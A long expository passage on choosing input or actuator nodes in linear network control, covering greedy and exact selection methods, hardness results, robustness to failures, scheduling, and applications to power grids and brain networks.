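Olshevsky's hardness proof converts hitting-set problems into control problems. Pequito and colleagues (2017) proved a full equivalence between minimal controllability and set cover, in which one chooses the fewest sets that together include every element. Set cover is the hitting-set problem with the roles of sets and elements exchanged, so each node becomes the set of eigenvectors that have a nonzero entry at that node. Designers can therefore choose the nodes with any set-cover algorithm, and almost all values in the corresponding entries of b will work.

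This assumes that the designer can choose the numbers in b freely, which is not possible when b must come from a fixed list of candidates. In the three-node example, a candidate (1, −1, 0) acts on nodes 1 and 2 but misses the first eigenvector, and its values can't be adjusted. Ballotta and Joseph (2026) treat the fixed-list case in *Minimal Actuator Selection for Linear Time-Invariant Systems*. With distinct eigenvalues, it is again a set-cover problem, except that a candidate b covers exactly the eigenvectors v for which v′b ≠ 0.

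If a repeated eigenvalue has g independent left eigenvectors, at least g inputs must have independent effects on them. Ballotta and Joseph write the general problem as an integer linear program, which standard software can solve exactly. The problem is simpler if, for every eigenvalue, any g of the candidate inputs that affect its eigenvectors have independent effects on them. The chosen inputs then only need to include g of those candidates for each eigenvalue.

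In their simulations, this condition held for nearly all random undirected networks but often failed for directed networks with few links. Greedy selection also did worse than in Olshevsky's trials. With candidates that each acted on one or two nodes, it chose up to three times as many inputs as the exact method in networks of up to 50 nodes. In larger networks, both methods needed only one. The exact method's running time grew much faster than greedy selection's, but the method remained practical at the sizes tested. Since a placement may stay in use for years, an exact solution is often worth the extra computing time.

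### The fewest inputs within an energy limit

Tzoumas and colleagues add a limit on energy. They look for the fewest nodes that keep log det W, and hence the volume of states reachable with one unit of energy, above a chosen threshold. Removing the threshold gives Olshevsky's problem, so theirs is also NP-hard.

Tzoumas and colleagues add inputs greedily, using the score log det(W + εI) with W rescaled, until the score reaches the floor. Because this score is submodular, the number of inputs is at most the smallest possible number multiplied by

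1 + log( (score with all inputs − score with none) / (score with all inputs − floor) ).

The denominator is the slack, the amount by which the score with every input exceeds the floor. If the scores with all inputs and with none differ by 1,000, a slack of 10 gives a factor of 5.6 and a slack of 0.1 gives 10.2. Setting the floor close to the score with every input therefore weakens the guarantee. As long as the slack is not extremely small and the energies are not extremely large, the factor grows like log n, the best any fast algorithm can guarantee.

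As before, if ε is small enough, any placement that reaches the floor makes the system controllable. The method can also help when the budget is fixed, if we raise or lower the floor until the placement just fits the budget.

A lower bound on the volume still allows one direction to require a lot of energy. Ballotta and colleagues report a 2015 theorem by Bianchin and colleagues about the hardest direction. It applies to discrete-time networks whose link weights are symmetric or can be made symmetric by rescaling the states. If all links have the same weight and 100 eigenvalues of A have absolute value at most 0.5, the theorem gives lower bounds on the energy needed to move the state one unit in the hardest direction.

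| Nodes with inputs | Energy in the hardest direction |
|---|---|
| 10 | at least 197,000 |
| 25 | at least 48 |
| 50 | at least 3 |

To keep this energy below a fixed limit, the number of inputs in such networks must grow in proportion to the number of these eigenvalues. The single inputs in Olshevsky's trials may not meet such a limit, since his criterion ignores energy. But Ballotta and colleagues also report that a ring with suitably asymmetric link weights can be steered from one node with an energy that stays bounded no matter how large the ring becomes.

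### Why one target can be harder than all of them

Bringing a system to one particular state may not require full controllability. Minimal reachability is the problem of finding the fewest inputs that can drive the system from a given starting state to a given target. This never takes more inputs than controllability and may take far fewer. In a network of n unconnected nodes, controllability requires an input at every node, but reaching a target that changes only one node takes one input.

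Finding the smallest set is much harder. *Minimal Reachability Problems* (2015) proved that the problem is NP-hard and proposed approximation algorithms. Jadbabaie and colleagues (2019) then showed, as Ballotta and colleagues summarise it, that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a solution within a factor of 2^((log n)^(1−δ)) of the optimum, up to a constant in the exponent, for any δ between 0 and 1. This result relies on a standard complexity-theory assumption stronger than P ≠ NP. It holds even if the system starts at rest, every node can receive an input and the final state may miss the target slightly.

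This factor grows faster than any power of log n but more slowly than any fixed power of n, such as √n. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out an algorithm that always comes within a factor of √n, so Ballotta and colleagues overstate it when they write that even the slightest improvement over putting an input at every node is intractable.

The two problems differ in how inputs contribute to the goal. For controllability, each eigenvector is a separate requirement that one input can meet, and adding more inputs doesn't undo this. To reach a single target, the inputs must combine to produce one specific vector, and an input that looks useless alone may be essential.

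Suppose three source nodes affect three outcome nodes, and inputs can enter only at the sources. The sources must end at zero. Each source can then move the outcomes only along a fixed direction, which is (1, 10, 0) for source 1, (1, −10, 0) for source 2 and (1, 0, 1) for source 3. The target is (2, 0, 0), which raises the first outcome by 2 and leaves the others unchanged. Sources 1 and 2 together reach it exactly, because their effects on the second outcome cancel.

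A greedy method that gets as close to the target as it can at each step starts with source 3, which reduces the squared distance from 4 to 2. Source 1 or source 2 alone would reduce it only to 3.96. But source 3 also moves the third outcome, which neither of the other sources can correct. The method uses all three inputs when two would be enough. Sources 1 and 2 together reduce the squared distance by about fifty times the sum of their separate reductions, so the reduction in squared distance does not have diminishing returns.

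Statisticians face the same difficulty in variable selection, where they try to explain data with as few variables as possible. The hardness proof translates that problem into a network like the one above, in which each input contributes one column of a data matrix. Inputs can also be placed directly at the outcome nodes, so the proof includes many copies of the outcomes to ensure that any small set of inputs leaves at least one copy without direct inputs. Reaching the target there requires solving the variable-selection problem.

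The theorem concerns targets that specify the final state of every node. Often people care about only one number, such as the average opinion in a group, and the problem is then easy. Any input that affects the number at all can bring it to any value. Choosing candidates in order of their individual weights is exactly optimal for a single outcome, and it also gives the fewest inputs that stay within an energy limit.

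Steering r numbers to a reachable target takes at most r inputs, because r linearly independent directions can produce any vector with r entries. When r is small, a computer can check every set of up to r candidate inputs. The problem becomes intractable when the target fixes many quantities, including side effects that must stay at zero.

Cowan and colleagues point out that a system that reaches its target state generally moves away from it unless that state is an equilibrium. Holding r independent quantities at freely chosen values takes at least r independent inputs, even when a single input can make the network controllable.

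## What changes when choices are restricted, inputs fail or the active set moves?

So far, the designer could choose any k candidates, and the chosen inputs worked throughout. In practice, rules often forbid some combinations, equipment breaks, people leave, and a shared channel may carry only a few signals at a time. Greedy selection can be adapted to all these cases, but its guarantees get weaker.

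### One input per department

Suppose an organisation permits at most one input in each department. This rule is an example of a matroid, which is a collection of permitted sets with three properties:

- The empty set is permitted.
- Removing members from a permitted set leaves a permitted set.
- If one permitted set is smaller than another, some member of the larger set can join the smaller one without breaking the rule.

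The department rule has the third property because the larger set covers more departments, so it includes at least one department that the smaller set does not. Limiting the total number of inputs to k also gives a matroid.

Greedy selection adds the candidate with the largest gain among those the rule still permits. For a submodular metric that never falls when inputs are added, Fisher, Nemhauser and Wolsey proved in 1978 that this achieves at least 50 per cent of the largest possible improvement, compared with 63 per cent when only the number of inputs is limited. They paired each greedy choice with a different member of the best set that the rule still permitted at that step. The paired input's gain was no larger than the greedy choice's, and by submodularity it cannot grow as more inputs are added. The best set's improvement is therefore at most twice the greedy set's.

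In the two-state network with A = −½I and base Gramian I, suppose one input must be chosen from each of two departments. Department X offers x₁ = (2.1, 0) and x₂ = (0, 2), while department Y offers only y = (2, 0). Greedy selection first takes x₁, which has a slightly larger gain than the others. It must then add y, which acts on the same state, and the determinant ends at 9.4. The best choice is x₂ and y, with a determinant of 25. Greedy selection achieves 70 per cent of the possible gain in log det W, below the 75 per cent guaranteed for two unrestricted inputs.

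### Controllability as a restriction on choices

A designer without base inputs may require the finished placement to make the network structurally controllable. The placements that meet this requirement do not form a matroid, because removing inputs can destroy structural controllability. Guo, Karaca and colleagues (2019) prove in *Actuator Placement for Optimizing Network Performance under Controllability Constraints* that the sets a designer can extend to a structurally controllable placement of K inputs do form a matroid.

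The proof uses the fact that an input at a node can cancel the influence of the node's neighbours. For the structural test, this is equivalent to setting the node's state directly. Earlier work had already established the matroid property for nodes whose states are set directly, called "leader" nodes.

Greedy selection also needs a quick test of whether a partial placement can still be completed. In *Actuator Placement under Structural Controllability using Forward and Reverse Greedy Algorithms*, Guo, Karaca and colleagues give such a test for networks in which every node can reach every other. It uses the same kind of matching as the count of driver nodes, with each input added as an extra link that ends at its own node. A set of k inputs can be extended to a valid placement of K inputs exactly when the largest matching has at least n − K + k links. The matching then misses at most K − k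 of the n nodes, and each remaining input can cover one of them.

In one of their examples, a hub has links to and from three outer nodes, and no node has a self-link. The largest matching has two links, so the network needs two inputs. With a budget of two, the test rules out the hub as a first choice, because inputs at the hub and one outer node would leave the other two outer nodes influenced only by the hub, in fixed proportion to each other. With a budget of three, the hub is allowed, because the other two inputs can go to outer nodes.

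As with the driver-node counts, the restriction almost disappears if every node in such a network has a self-link, because it then excludes only the empty placement.

### Adding inputs or taking them away

Guo and colleagues score placements by average energy, with εI added to the Gramian. Their version of the submodularity ratio γ compares an input's gain before and after other inputs are added. The forward method, which adds inputs one at a time, achieves at least γ³/(1 + γ³) of the largest possible improvement. This bound is 50 per cent for γ = 1 and 11 per cent for γ = 0.5.

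Closing even 50 per cent of the gap between no inputs and the best placement means little here, because the starting point is so poor. With no inputs, tr((W + εI)⁻¹) equals n/ε, which is about 121,000 in the 23-node test. The best placement of eight inputs has an average-energy metric tr(W⁻¹) of 6,053, so a placement that closed only half the gap would still have a value about ten times as high.

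The reverse method starts with inputs at all nodes and repeatedly removes the one whose loss raises the energy least, as long as the remaining nodes still include a valid placement. The total increase in energy, measured from the level with every input in place, is guaranteed to be at most a multiple of the smallest possible increase. That multiple depends on how many inputs are removed and on the submodularity ratio and curvature of the energy increase as a function of the inputs removed. With a ratio of 0.9 and a curvature of 0.1, it is about 5 for 20 removals and about 8 for 100. But in the 23-node test the measured ratio was below 0.01, so the multiple has more than a hundred digits.

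The methods did far better than these guarantees. The table shows tr(W⁻¹), where lower is better. The last two rows come from a standard test model of a power grid with 118 buses, the junctions where lines, generators and loads meet.

| Task | Forward | Reverse | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 23 nodes | 9,227 | 12,126 | 6,053 (optimum) |
| 50 of 118 buses | 70 million | 30 million | 4.5 billion (best of 100,000 random sets) |
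| 70 of 118 buses | 194,000 | 125,000 | 4.4 million (best of 100,000 random sets) |

Guo and colleagues also compared the forward and reverse methods on 20 random networks of 23 nodes. Each method gave the lower energy on ten networks, but on two networks the forward method's energy was almost five times that of the reverse method. They recommend running both and keeping the better result. The reverse method took 665 seconds for all 20 networks and the forward method took 8,205, mainly because the reverse method needed fewer matching tests.

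In their results, the best of 10,000 random sets also beat both greedy methods on 18 of the 20 networks, although 10,000 sets are only about 2 per cent of the possible choices. Random search is therefore a serious alternative to greedy selection when the network is small and the metric is not submodular. On the power grid, where random sets cover a negligible share of the possible choices, both greedy methods beat random search by a factor of at least 20.

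### Inputs with different prices

A spending limit on inputs with unequal costs is generally not a matroid. With a budget of 10, a set containing one input that costs 10 is permitted, and so is a set of two inputs that cost 5 each. But adding either of the cheaper inputs to the expensive one would exceed the budget, so the third property fails.

A greedy rule for such a budget picks the input with the largest gain per unit of cost, but it can perform badly. Suppose one input costs 1 and adds 0.2, while another costs 10 and adds 1.9. The rule picks the first because its ratio is slightly higher, and then has too little budget left for the second. For submodular metrics, a simple fix is to use either the greedy set or the best single input within the budget, whichever adds more. This guarantees about 32 per cent of the best possible gain, because the greedy set plus the first input that didn't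 fit the budget would reach at least 63 per cent, so one of the two options must reach at least half of that.

*Actuator Scheduling for Linear Systems* (2022) develops a convex relaxation for the case where one input is active at a time and all inputs cost the same, then extends it to several active inputs with different costs.

### When any s inputs may fail

To be controllable, a network with distinct eigenvalues needs at least one input acting on each left eigenvector. To remain controllable after any s inputs fail, it needs at least s + 1 inputs acting on each eigenvector. This ensures that at least one remains, whereas s failures could remove every input acting on an eigenvector that had only s.

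The three-node network from the previous section is controllable from any two nodes, but it needs inputs at all three to stay controllable if one input fails. One input per node can't protect it against two failures, because only two of the inputs act on each eigenvector and both may fail. The designer would have to install duplicate inputs.

Pequito and colleagues, who proved that minimal controllability is equivalent to set cover, reduce this version to set multi-cover, in which each element must be covered several times. The usual greedy method repeatedly adds the input that meets the most unmet requirements, counting each eigenvector at most s + 1 times. This count is submodular, so the number of inputs stays within a factor of about 1 + log n of the minimum, however many failures the design allows for. Adding s copies of every member of a minimal set also works but can take more inputs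 than necessary. In the three-node network with s = 1, it takes four instead of three. Copies also help only if they don't fail together, as two devices on the same power supply might.

### When the best placement is fragile

A network that stays controllable after inputs fail may need enormous energy to control, so a designer may prefer to maximise the value of a graded metric after the worst failure. In the first worked example, the candidate inputs b₁ and b₂ were strong and identical, while b₃ was weaker and pushed the other state. The log-determinant metric was higher for b₁ and b₃ than for b₁ and b₂.

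| Placement | log det W, both inputs work | log det W after the worst single failure |
|---|---|---|
| b₁ and b₃ | 2.30 | 0.69 |
| b₁ and b₂ | 2.20 | 1.61 |

If b₁ fails, the placement with b₁ and b₃ has only the weak input b₃ left. The duplicates are slightly worse in normal operation but much better after a failure. They also need less average energy after the worst failure, with tr(W⁻¹) = 1.2, compared with 1.5 for b₁ and b₃.

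Ordinary greedy selection doesn't work for the score after the worst failure, because that score can have increasing returns. For example, if one input fails, b₂ adds nothing to the score when chosen first, because the failure removes it, but it adds 1.61 when chosen after b₁.

In 2017, Tzoumas, Gatsis, Jadbabaie and Pappas proposed a method for this problem, in which an adversary sees the chosen set and removes the s inputs whose loss does the most damage. The method first takes the s candidates with the largest individual gains as bait. It then chooses the other k − s inputs greedily, as if they were the whole placement. In the example, it takes one of the duplicates (b₁ or its twin) as bait and then takes the other, which gives the best placement against one failure.

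If the adversary removes all the bait, the greedy part remains intact. It achieves at least 63 per cent of what any placement could retain, because the adversary could remove the same strong candidates from any other placement and leave at most k − s other inputs in it. If the adversary removes some greedy choices instead, at least as many bait inputs remain, each with an individual gain at least as large as that of any lost choice. The remaining inputs therefore keep at least a fraction 1 − α of the greedy part's value, where α is the curvature. They also keep at least a fraction 1/(s + 1), because each lost greedy choice was worth no more than a remaining bait input. The guarantee is 63 per cent of the larger fraction, which is at least 32 per cent for one failure.

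Planning for an adversary can be too cautious if failures are random and rare. If each input in the example fails independently with the same probability, the duplicates have the higher average log det W only when that probability exceeds about 10 per cent. The average over random failures is also easier to optimise than the worst case. An average of submodular functions is submodular, so ordinary greedy selection keeps its 63 per cent guarantee.

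### Letting the active input change

A schedule specifies which inputs act at each moment. Time usually runs in steps, x(t + 1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), with a limit on how many inputs can act at each step. If k steps remain after input b acts, its effect on the final state is Aᵏb, and it adds (Aᵏb)(Aᵏb)′ to the Gramian.

Switching can make a network controllable with few inputs active at once. If the nodes are unconnected and keep their state (A = I), a fixed placement needs an input at every node, but a schedule can visit the nodes in turn with only one input active at a time. Ballotta and colleagues report a general theorem that a controllable system remains controllable under a limit on active inputs per step if the limit is at least 1 and at least n − rank A, and that n steps are then enough. Switching saves bandwidth or attention, but not necessarily equipment, because every input used must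 still be installed.

In *Heterogeneity of Central Nodes Explains the Benefits of Time-Varying Control Scheduling*, Nozari, Pasqualetti and Cortés (2016) ask when switching between input nodes beats the best fixed input. They mostly use the trace metric, under which an input at node i with k steps to go adds the squared length of column i of Aᵏ, whatever the other inputs do. The designer can therefore find the best schedule by choosing the best node for each step separately. Early on, the best node is the one whose influence spreads furthest in the long run, but near the deadline it is the one with the strongest immediate effect on its neighbours.

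For example, suppose node 1 passes its state to node 3 with weight 2, after which the effect vanishes, and node 2 keeps its state. Over four steps, acting only at node 1 gives a trace of 1 + 4 + 0 + 0 = 5, and acting only at node 2 gives 4. Using node 2 for the first two steps and node 1 for the last two gives 7, which is 40 per cent more than the best fixed choice.

If the same node is best for every k, switching adds nothing to the trace. Nozari and colleagues found a gain of about 20 per cent in a network of 500 US airports and none in a student social network at the University of California, Irvine. Of the 100,000 random networks they generated, more than 80 per cent gained from switching. Among those where the same node was best at both the shortest and the longest range, fewer than half gained, and the average gain was at most 3 per cent.

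These figures may understate the benefit for other metrics. In a five-node example, the gain was 35 per cent for the trace and larger for every other metric. Nozari and colleagues used the trace for networks of more than about 15 nodes because the other metrics became numerically unworkable. Even with the best schedule, the smallest eigenvalue in the five-node example was orders of magnitude below 1, so some directions remained very hard to reach.

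### Is submodularity over schedules an open question?

Ballotta and colleagues write in their survey that nobody has yet proved or disproved that common Gramian metrics are submodular or supermodular functions of time-varying schedules. They say this is why it is hard to say how well greedy scheduling performs.

For the metrics discussed here, however, existing results seem to answer the question. A schedule is a set of (input, time step) pairs. As long as A is fixed, each pair adds its own positive semidefinite matrix to the Gramian, just as each input does in a fixed placement. The earlier proofs use only this property. The trace is therefore modular over schedules, as the calculation by Nozari and colleagues also shows, while the rank and log det(W + εI) are submodular.

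The counterexamples also apply to schedules. If A = I, an input b adds bb′ to the Gramian whenever it acts, so Olshevsky's five inputs still violate diminishing returns for average energy, and the three inputs from the worked example still do so for the smallest eigenvalue.

A limit on the number of active inputs at each time step works like the department rule, with time steps in place of departments. Greedy scheduling therefore achieves at least half of the largest possible improvement in log det(W + εI). This guarantee does not extend to sensor schedules in general, because random disturbances between measurements prevent their information from simply adding up.

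It is still unknown whether greedy scheduling has a useful guarantee for average energy. Kondapi, Sriram and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Actuator Scheduling for Discrete-Time Linear Dynamical Systems*, prove a guarantee for tr((W + εI)⁻¹) under a per-step limit. They call the bound loose: it guarantees a share of the improvement over the empty schedule, where the trace is n/ε, and that share can shrink in proportion to ε.

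Their simulations are more encouraging. In 500 random networks, each with 20 nodes and an input at every node, schedules with 10 or 15 active inputs per step needed little more energy than using all 20 throughout. Fixed sets of the same size needed more energy than the schedules did. In large random systems, the energy needed relative to using all inputs was roughly inversely proportional to the share of active inputs, so halving that share about doubled the energy.

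### How greedy scheduling can lose controllability

A guarantee for log det(W + εI) doesn't ensure that the finished schedule makes the system controllable. *Pointwise-Sparse Actuator Scheduling for Linear Systems With Controllability Guarantee* (Ballotta, Joseph and Thete, 2024) gives an example with five states, seven inputs and five steps, in which only one input can act per step. State 5 passes its value to state 4 at every step and keeps none of it. Only input 4 affects state 5, so state 5 ends at zero unless input 4 acts in the last step.

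Greedy selection on average energy, with a small εI added, first assigns the last step to input 7, which acts on several states at once. That fills the last step, and no later choice can change the final value of state 5. In this example, every schedule that makes the system controllable uses input 4 in each of the last four steps. The first step must use an input that acts on state 3, because state 3 neither affects the other states nor is affected by them.

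The problem arises because A erases some directions. An earlier input can't supply a direction that A erases before the deadline, so later inputs must supply it. The algorithm by Ballotta, Joseph and Thete works out which directions each step must supply and reserves enough inputs for them. They prove that it can make these reservations for each step separately, without exceeding the limit, whenever the limit permits controllability. The algorithm then adds any inputs still needed for full rank and fills the remaining places with inputs that reduce energy. Another version makes random swaps among schedules that keep the system controllable, which can reduce energy further but takes more computation.

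Kondapi and colleagues instead repeat the greedy run with smaller and smaller ε until the Gramian has full rank. They acknowledge that it may never reach full rank, although it always did in their experiments.

### A few active inputs on average

Siami, Olshevsky and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Deterministic and Randomized Actuator Scheduling With Guaranteed Performance Bounds*, obtain much stronger guarantees under a looser limit. Their schedules use at most d inputs per step on average, so more can act at some moments if fewer act at others. As Ballotta and colleagues report the deterministic result, an efficient algorithm finds a schedule over T steps, with weights on its input-time pairs, whose Gramian W(S) satisfies

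(1 − ε)W ⪯ W(S) ⪯ (1 + ε)W, where ε = 2/(√(dT/n) + √(n/(dT))).

Here W is the Gramian with all inputs active throughout, and ε is the approximation error, not the small number added to W elsewhere. The inequality limits the extra energy in every direction, so a single schedule works for all the energy metrics. With T = n steps, the bound depends only on d:

| Average number of active inputs | ε | Energy compared with using all inputs |
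|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | at most 5 times |
| 25 | 0.38 | at most 1.6 times |
| 100 | 0.20 | at most 1.25 times |

The method comes from graph theory, where a small number of reweighted links can approximate a dense network. A common alternative draws the pairs at random, each with probability proportional to v′W⁻¹v, where v is the pair's effect on the final state. This quantity is the energy that the full set of inputs would need to reach v, so the sampling favours pairs that move the state in directions few others do. A standard theorem on random matrices gives the same kind of two-sided bound with high probability after roughly n log n/ε² draws, about a factor of log n more than the deterministic method needs.

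What these guarantees mean in practice depends heavily on the weights. A weight w multiplies the input column by √w, so the same signal pushes √w times as hard. Suppose 1,000 unconnected nodes keep their state, each has its own input, and 25 inputs are active at each of 1,000 steps. With all inputs active throughout, the Gramian would be 1,000 times the identity. An evenly spread schedule uses each input 25 times, so its unweighted Gramian is only 25 times the identity. Matching the full Gramian takes a weight of 40, so each input must push more than six times as hard for the same counted energy. If the equipment can't do that, steering takes 40 times as much energy as with all inputs active.

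## Are the best-connected nodes the best places to act?

The nodes with the most links, called hubs, are not always the best places to act on a network, though they are the intuitive choice. Network science has several measures of a node's importance. Degree counts its links, betweenness counts the shortest paths between other nodes that run through it, and PageRank scores it higher when important nodes link to it. All three depend only on the wiring and leave out how quickly nodes decay, how much time is available and where the other inputs are, any of which can make a hub a poor choice.

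### Scoring one node at a time

Summers and colleagues define three control energy centralities, which do take the dynamics into account. Each one imagines a single input at node i and scores its Gramian Wᵢ:

- Average controllability centrality is tr Wᵢ.
- Average control energy centrality is −tr(Wᵢ†), where the pseudo-inverse Wᵢ† inverts Wᵢ in the directions that node i can steer and ignores the rest.
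- Volumetric control energy centrality is the logarithm of the product of the non-zero eigenvalues of Wᵢ.

The average and volumetric control energy centralities have a serious flaw, because they score a node only on the directions it can steer. Suppose node 1 affects node 2, nothing affects node 1, and A has rows (−1, 0) and (1, −1). An input at node 1 can steer both states, while an input at node 2 can steer only the second. But the average control energy centrality is −12 for node 1 and −2 for node 2, so it ranks node 2 higher, as does the volumetric version. Only the trace ranks node 1 first, with 0.75 against 0.5.

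A different problem with the trace is that the score it gives a hub depends on the diagonal of A. Suppose a hub has links of strength one to and from three outer nodes, and the system runs for one unit of time. In one common model, A contains only the links, while in another, used for opinion averaging, every node's state moves towards those of its neighbours.

| Model | tr Wᵢ, input at the hub | tr Wᵢ, input at an outer node |
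|---|---|---|
| links only | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| drift towards neighbours | 0.34 | 0.55 |

A push at the hub spreads and grows in the model with links only, but with averaging it flattens out quickly because three neighbours pull the hub back at once. The same contrast holds in any undirected network with links of strength one. Over a short time T, a node with d links has a Gramian trace of about T + ⅔dT³ in the first model and T − dT² in the second, so extra links raise the trace with links only but lower it with averaging.

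### Sharing a budget over all nodes

Sato and Terasaki (2022), in *Controllability scores for selecting control nodes of large-scale network systems*, score all the nodes together. They give every node its own input and divide a fixed budget among the inputs in shares p₁, …, pₙ that add up to 1, so the Gramian is W(p) = p₁W₁ + … + pₙWₙ. The shares that maximise log det W(p) are the volumetric controllability scores, and those that minimise tr(W(p)⁻¹) are the average energy controllability scores. This is essentially the convex relaxation from the discussion of greedy selection, with a budget of one input and no base inputs. In the two-node example, node 1 has a volumetric score of 0.67 and an average energy score of 0.58, so both scores are higher for the node that can steer the whole network.

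Sato and Terasaki compare the measures on a stable network with ten nodes. The table shows some of them, and its second column gives the number of independent directions each node can steer alone.

| Node | Directions | Average control energy centrality | Volumetric score | Average energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | −5.52 | 0.361 | 0.237 |
| 9 | 3 | −5.32 | 0.296 | 0.172 |
| 3 | 2 | −1.88 | 0.187 | 0.200 |
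| 2 | 3 | −3.50 | 0.151 | 0.202 |
| 1 | 2 | −1.94 | 0.000 | 0.138 |
| 5, 6 and 8 | 1 each | −0.60 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The older centrality ranks three dead ends highest and node 7 lowest. Both new scores rank node 7 first, which seems right because it influences every node except node 9.

But the new scores are shares of a budget spread over all the nodes, and picking the k highest can still produce a bad placement. No other node influences node 9, so the network is controllable only if node 9 has an input. The three highest average energy scores belong to nodes 7, 2 and 3, which leaves out node 9, whereas inputs at nodes 7 and 9 alone control the whole network. The two highest volumetric scores happen to belong to that pair.

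A high score doesn't mean a high marginal gain either. At the volumetric optimum, every node with a positive share has the same marginal gain in log det W(p), tr(W(p)⁻¹Wᵢ) = n, and no node has a larger one. If one of these nodes had a larger gain than another, shifting some of the other's share to it would raise the determinant. So a node with a share of 0.36 and one with a share of 0.15 are equally good places for the next small addition. Greedy selection avoids this confusion because it recalculates every gain after each choice.

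The scores also depend on the time horizon T. Sato and Kawamura (2024), in *Uniqueness Analysis of Controllability Scores and Their Application to Brain Networks*, prove that both scores become essentially uniform when T is very short. Inputs then have no time to travel along links, so W(p) is close to T times a diagonal matrix of the shares, and the best choice is to give every node, hub or not, an equal share.

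In real brain networks, modelled with drift towards neighbours, hubs tend to have higher average energy scores but slightly lower volumetric scores than other nodes. The average energy score has a correlation of about 0.64 with degree and with PageRank, and 0.68 with betweenness. The volumetric score has weak negative correlations with all three, between −0.26 and −0.30. The wiring and the dynamics are the same for both scores, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of metric.

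In follow-up work, *Controllability Allocation Scores for Targeted Network Intervention* (2025) extends the approach to chosen targets, and *Infinite-horizon controllability scores for linear time-invariant systems* (2026) extends it to an infinite time horizon.

### Ten new links for the European grid

In the grid model from the first section, Summers and colleagues choose ten of the 2,701 possible direct-current links, and the map of chosen links changes with the metric.

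With the trace metric, the best three links are fairly long and connect the north-east of the continent to the south-west and the north-west to the south-east. They act on slow swings of the generators' rotor angles that die out gradually. The next-best links cluster in the south-east, where the existing grid has few connections. The first few links contribute far more to the trace than the rest.

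Greedy selection on the log determinant places the links quite differently. They are generally longer and more evenly spread, and no two of the ten share a bus. They also act on weakly damped swings, but distribute their effort differently among those swings. The trial on 10,000 random systems showed the same trade-off between the large and small eigenvalues of the Gramian.

Neither map simply picks out the best-connected nodes. Even optimising the trace metric, which can be increased by strengthening directions that are already easy to control, places several links where the grid is sparse. Summers and colleagues stress that they ignore political and economic considerations, and they score the placements only on the linearised model. They also treat each link as an ideal current source that responds instantly, which a real converter only approximates.

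### Hubs in the brain

Brain networks allow a more direct test, because researchers can compare inputs at well-connected and poorly connected regions. In *The impact of input node placement*, Alizadeh Darbandi, Fornito and Ghasemi (2024) built networks of 90 regions from scans of seven healthy people, linking regions where the scans indicated a bundle of nerve fibres. They found that a single input is most efficient at a hub, a region with many links. With several inputs, using only hubs is inefficient because they are densely connected to one another, and a mixture of high-degree and low-degree regions works better.

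The same team's preprint, *The impact of input node placement in the controllability of brain networks* (2023), scores each brain region in nine people by tr W over one unit of time, with that region as the only input. In one brain, the best region's trace was about 4,000 times the worst's. Across all nine, regions with a trace of the same order of magnitude as the best had 21 links on average, compared with 1.8 for regions with a trace close to the worst.

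These numbers are weaker evidence about energy than they seem. Both papers use tr W in place of average energy because the two are inversely related, but only an inequality connects them. Their model also includes links but no decay, and in that version the trace favours hubs. The largest eigenvalue of A is at least the average number of links per region, which is about 12 to 14 here. In one unit of time, the squared size of the fastest-growing pattern of activity therefore increases more than ten-billion-fold and dominates the trace. The trace mostly measures how strongly a region feeds that pattern, and hubs feed it strongly almost by construction.

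The trace also cannot show that hubs work badly together, because it is modular. The case for mixed sets has to rest on the other quantity in these papers, the longest control chain, which is the largest number of links between any node and its nearest input. In a five-node example, moving one of two inputs shortens the longest chain from three links to two and reduces tr(W⁻¹), the proper measure of average energy, by two orders of magnitude.

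Placing inputs to shorten this chain is a covering problem. A second hub directly linked to the first brings few new regions closer to an input, while a region with only one link stays far from any input until one is placed on it or its neighbour. In one of the nine brains, nine well-chosen regions, a tenth of the total, were enough to put every connected region within one link of an input. *Controllability Analysis of Functional Brain Networks* (2020), which links regions by their activity instead of their fibres, similarly finds that control nodes are likely to be weakly connected areas, because inputs elsewhere do not easily cover them.

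Other brain studies suggest that hubs are good places to act. *Optimally controlling the human connectome* (2016) reports that regions with many strong connections contribute a disproportionate share of the control energy, and that disrupting the densely linked group of hubs makes transitions require more energy. *The physics of brain network structure, function, and control* (2018), a review, describes work in which the best control nodes tended to have high degree.

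Much of this disagreement arises because the studies addressed different questions. In the 2016 study, the algorithm also selected which regions should change their activity. It selected highly connected regions and left out weakly connected ones, so acting at hubs makes sense. *Controllability of structural brain networks* chose control nodes one at a time, so its results apply to single inputs and don't show which regions work well together.

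### What if A is wrong?

Sato and Terasaki state that their scores cannot be defined without A, and this is true of every Gramian metric. In practice A is an estimate, and some errors in it matter much more than others.

When the time horizon is infinite, an error in the system's overall speed does not change how the trace, log-determinant and average-energy metrics rank placements, because if every entry of A is too large by a factor c, every Gramian is too small by the same factor. With a finite horizon, the error has the same effect as changing the time allowed, which can alter the ranking.

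Errors in relative strengths matter more, especially for the hard directions. If an error in A changes the Gramian W by a matrix whose eigenvalues are at most δ in absolute value, each eigenvalue of W moves by at most δ. A shift of that size is negligible for a large eigenvalue but may be many times the size of a small one. The trace is therefore fairly robust, while the average and worst-case energies can change drastically. In the earlier example of two nodes that share one signal, a small change in one decay rate cut the energy of a move by a factor of about 90.

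The brain studies handle uncertain link strengths by setting them all to one and relying on distances. This avoids errors in the strengths but not errors from missing links. In the preprint, a threshold removed weak connections and left at least one region with no links in seven of the nine brains. These regions often included an amygdala, which does have connections in a healthy person. The analysis dropped the unlinked regions from the network.

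In *Sensor Placement in District Heating Networks Using Frequency-Domain Gramians*, Sibeijn, Pequito and colleagues (2025) give a rare numerical comparison of placements from a better and a cruder model. A district heating network carries hot water from a plant to buildings, and the flow rises and falls with daily demand, so A changes over time. The paper concerns sensor placement, which is the dual of input placement and uses the same mathematics. Sibeijn and colleagues simulated a ten-node network and chose two equal-sized sets of temperature sensors, one using a Gramian that accounts for the daily cycle and the other using a constant A averaged over the cycle. They then compared how accurately a standard estimator reconstructed the temperatures from each set.

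The better model reduced the error by up to 7.6 per cent without return pipes and up to 18.2 per cent with them. In one of six cases for each layout, it increased the error by about 1 per cent. Using the averaged model therefore usually made the estimates somewhat less accurate, but its placements were still usable. The Gramians were a poor predictor of the benefit. In the case where the Gramian ratio between the two placements was largest, about 21, the supposedly better sensors gave slightly worse estimates.

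A designer with several plausible versions of A can maximise the average log determinant across them. As with random failures, greedy selection keeps its 63 per cent guarantee for the average, provided the base inputs make the network controllable in every version. Running the selection separately on each version is also useful. Inputs that are selected every time are safe choices, and the others probably depend on uncertain details of A.

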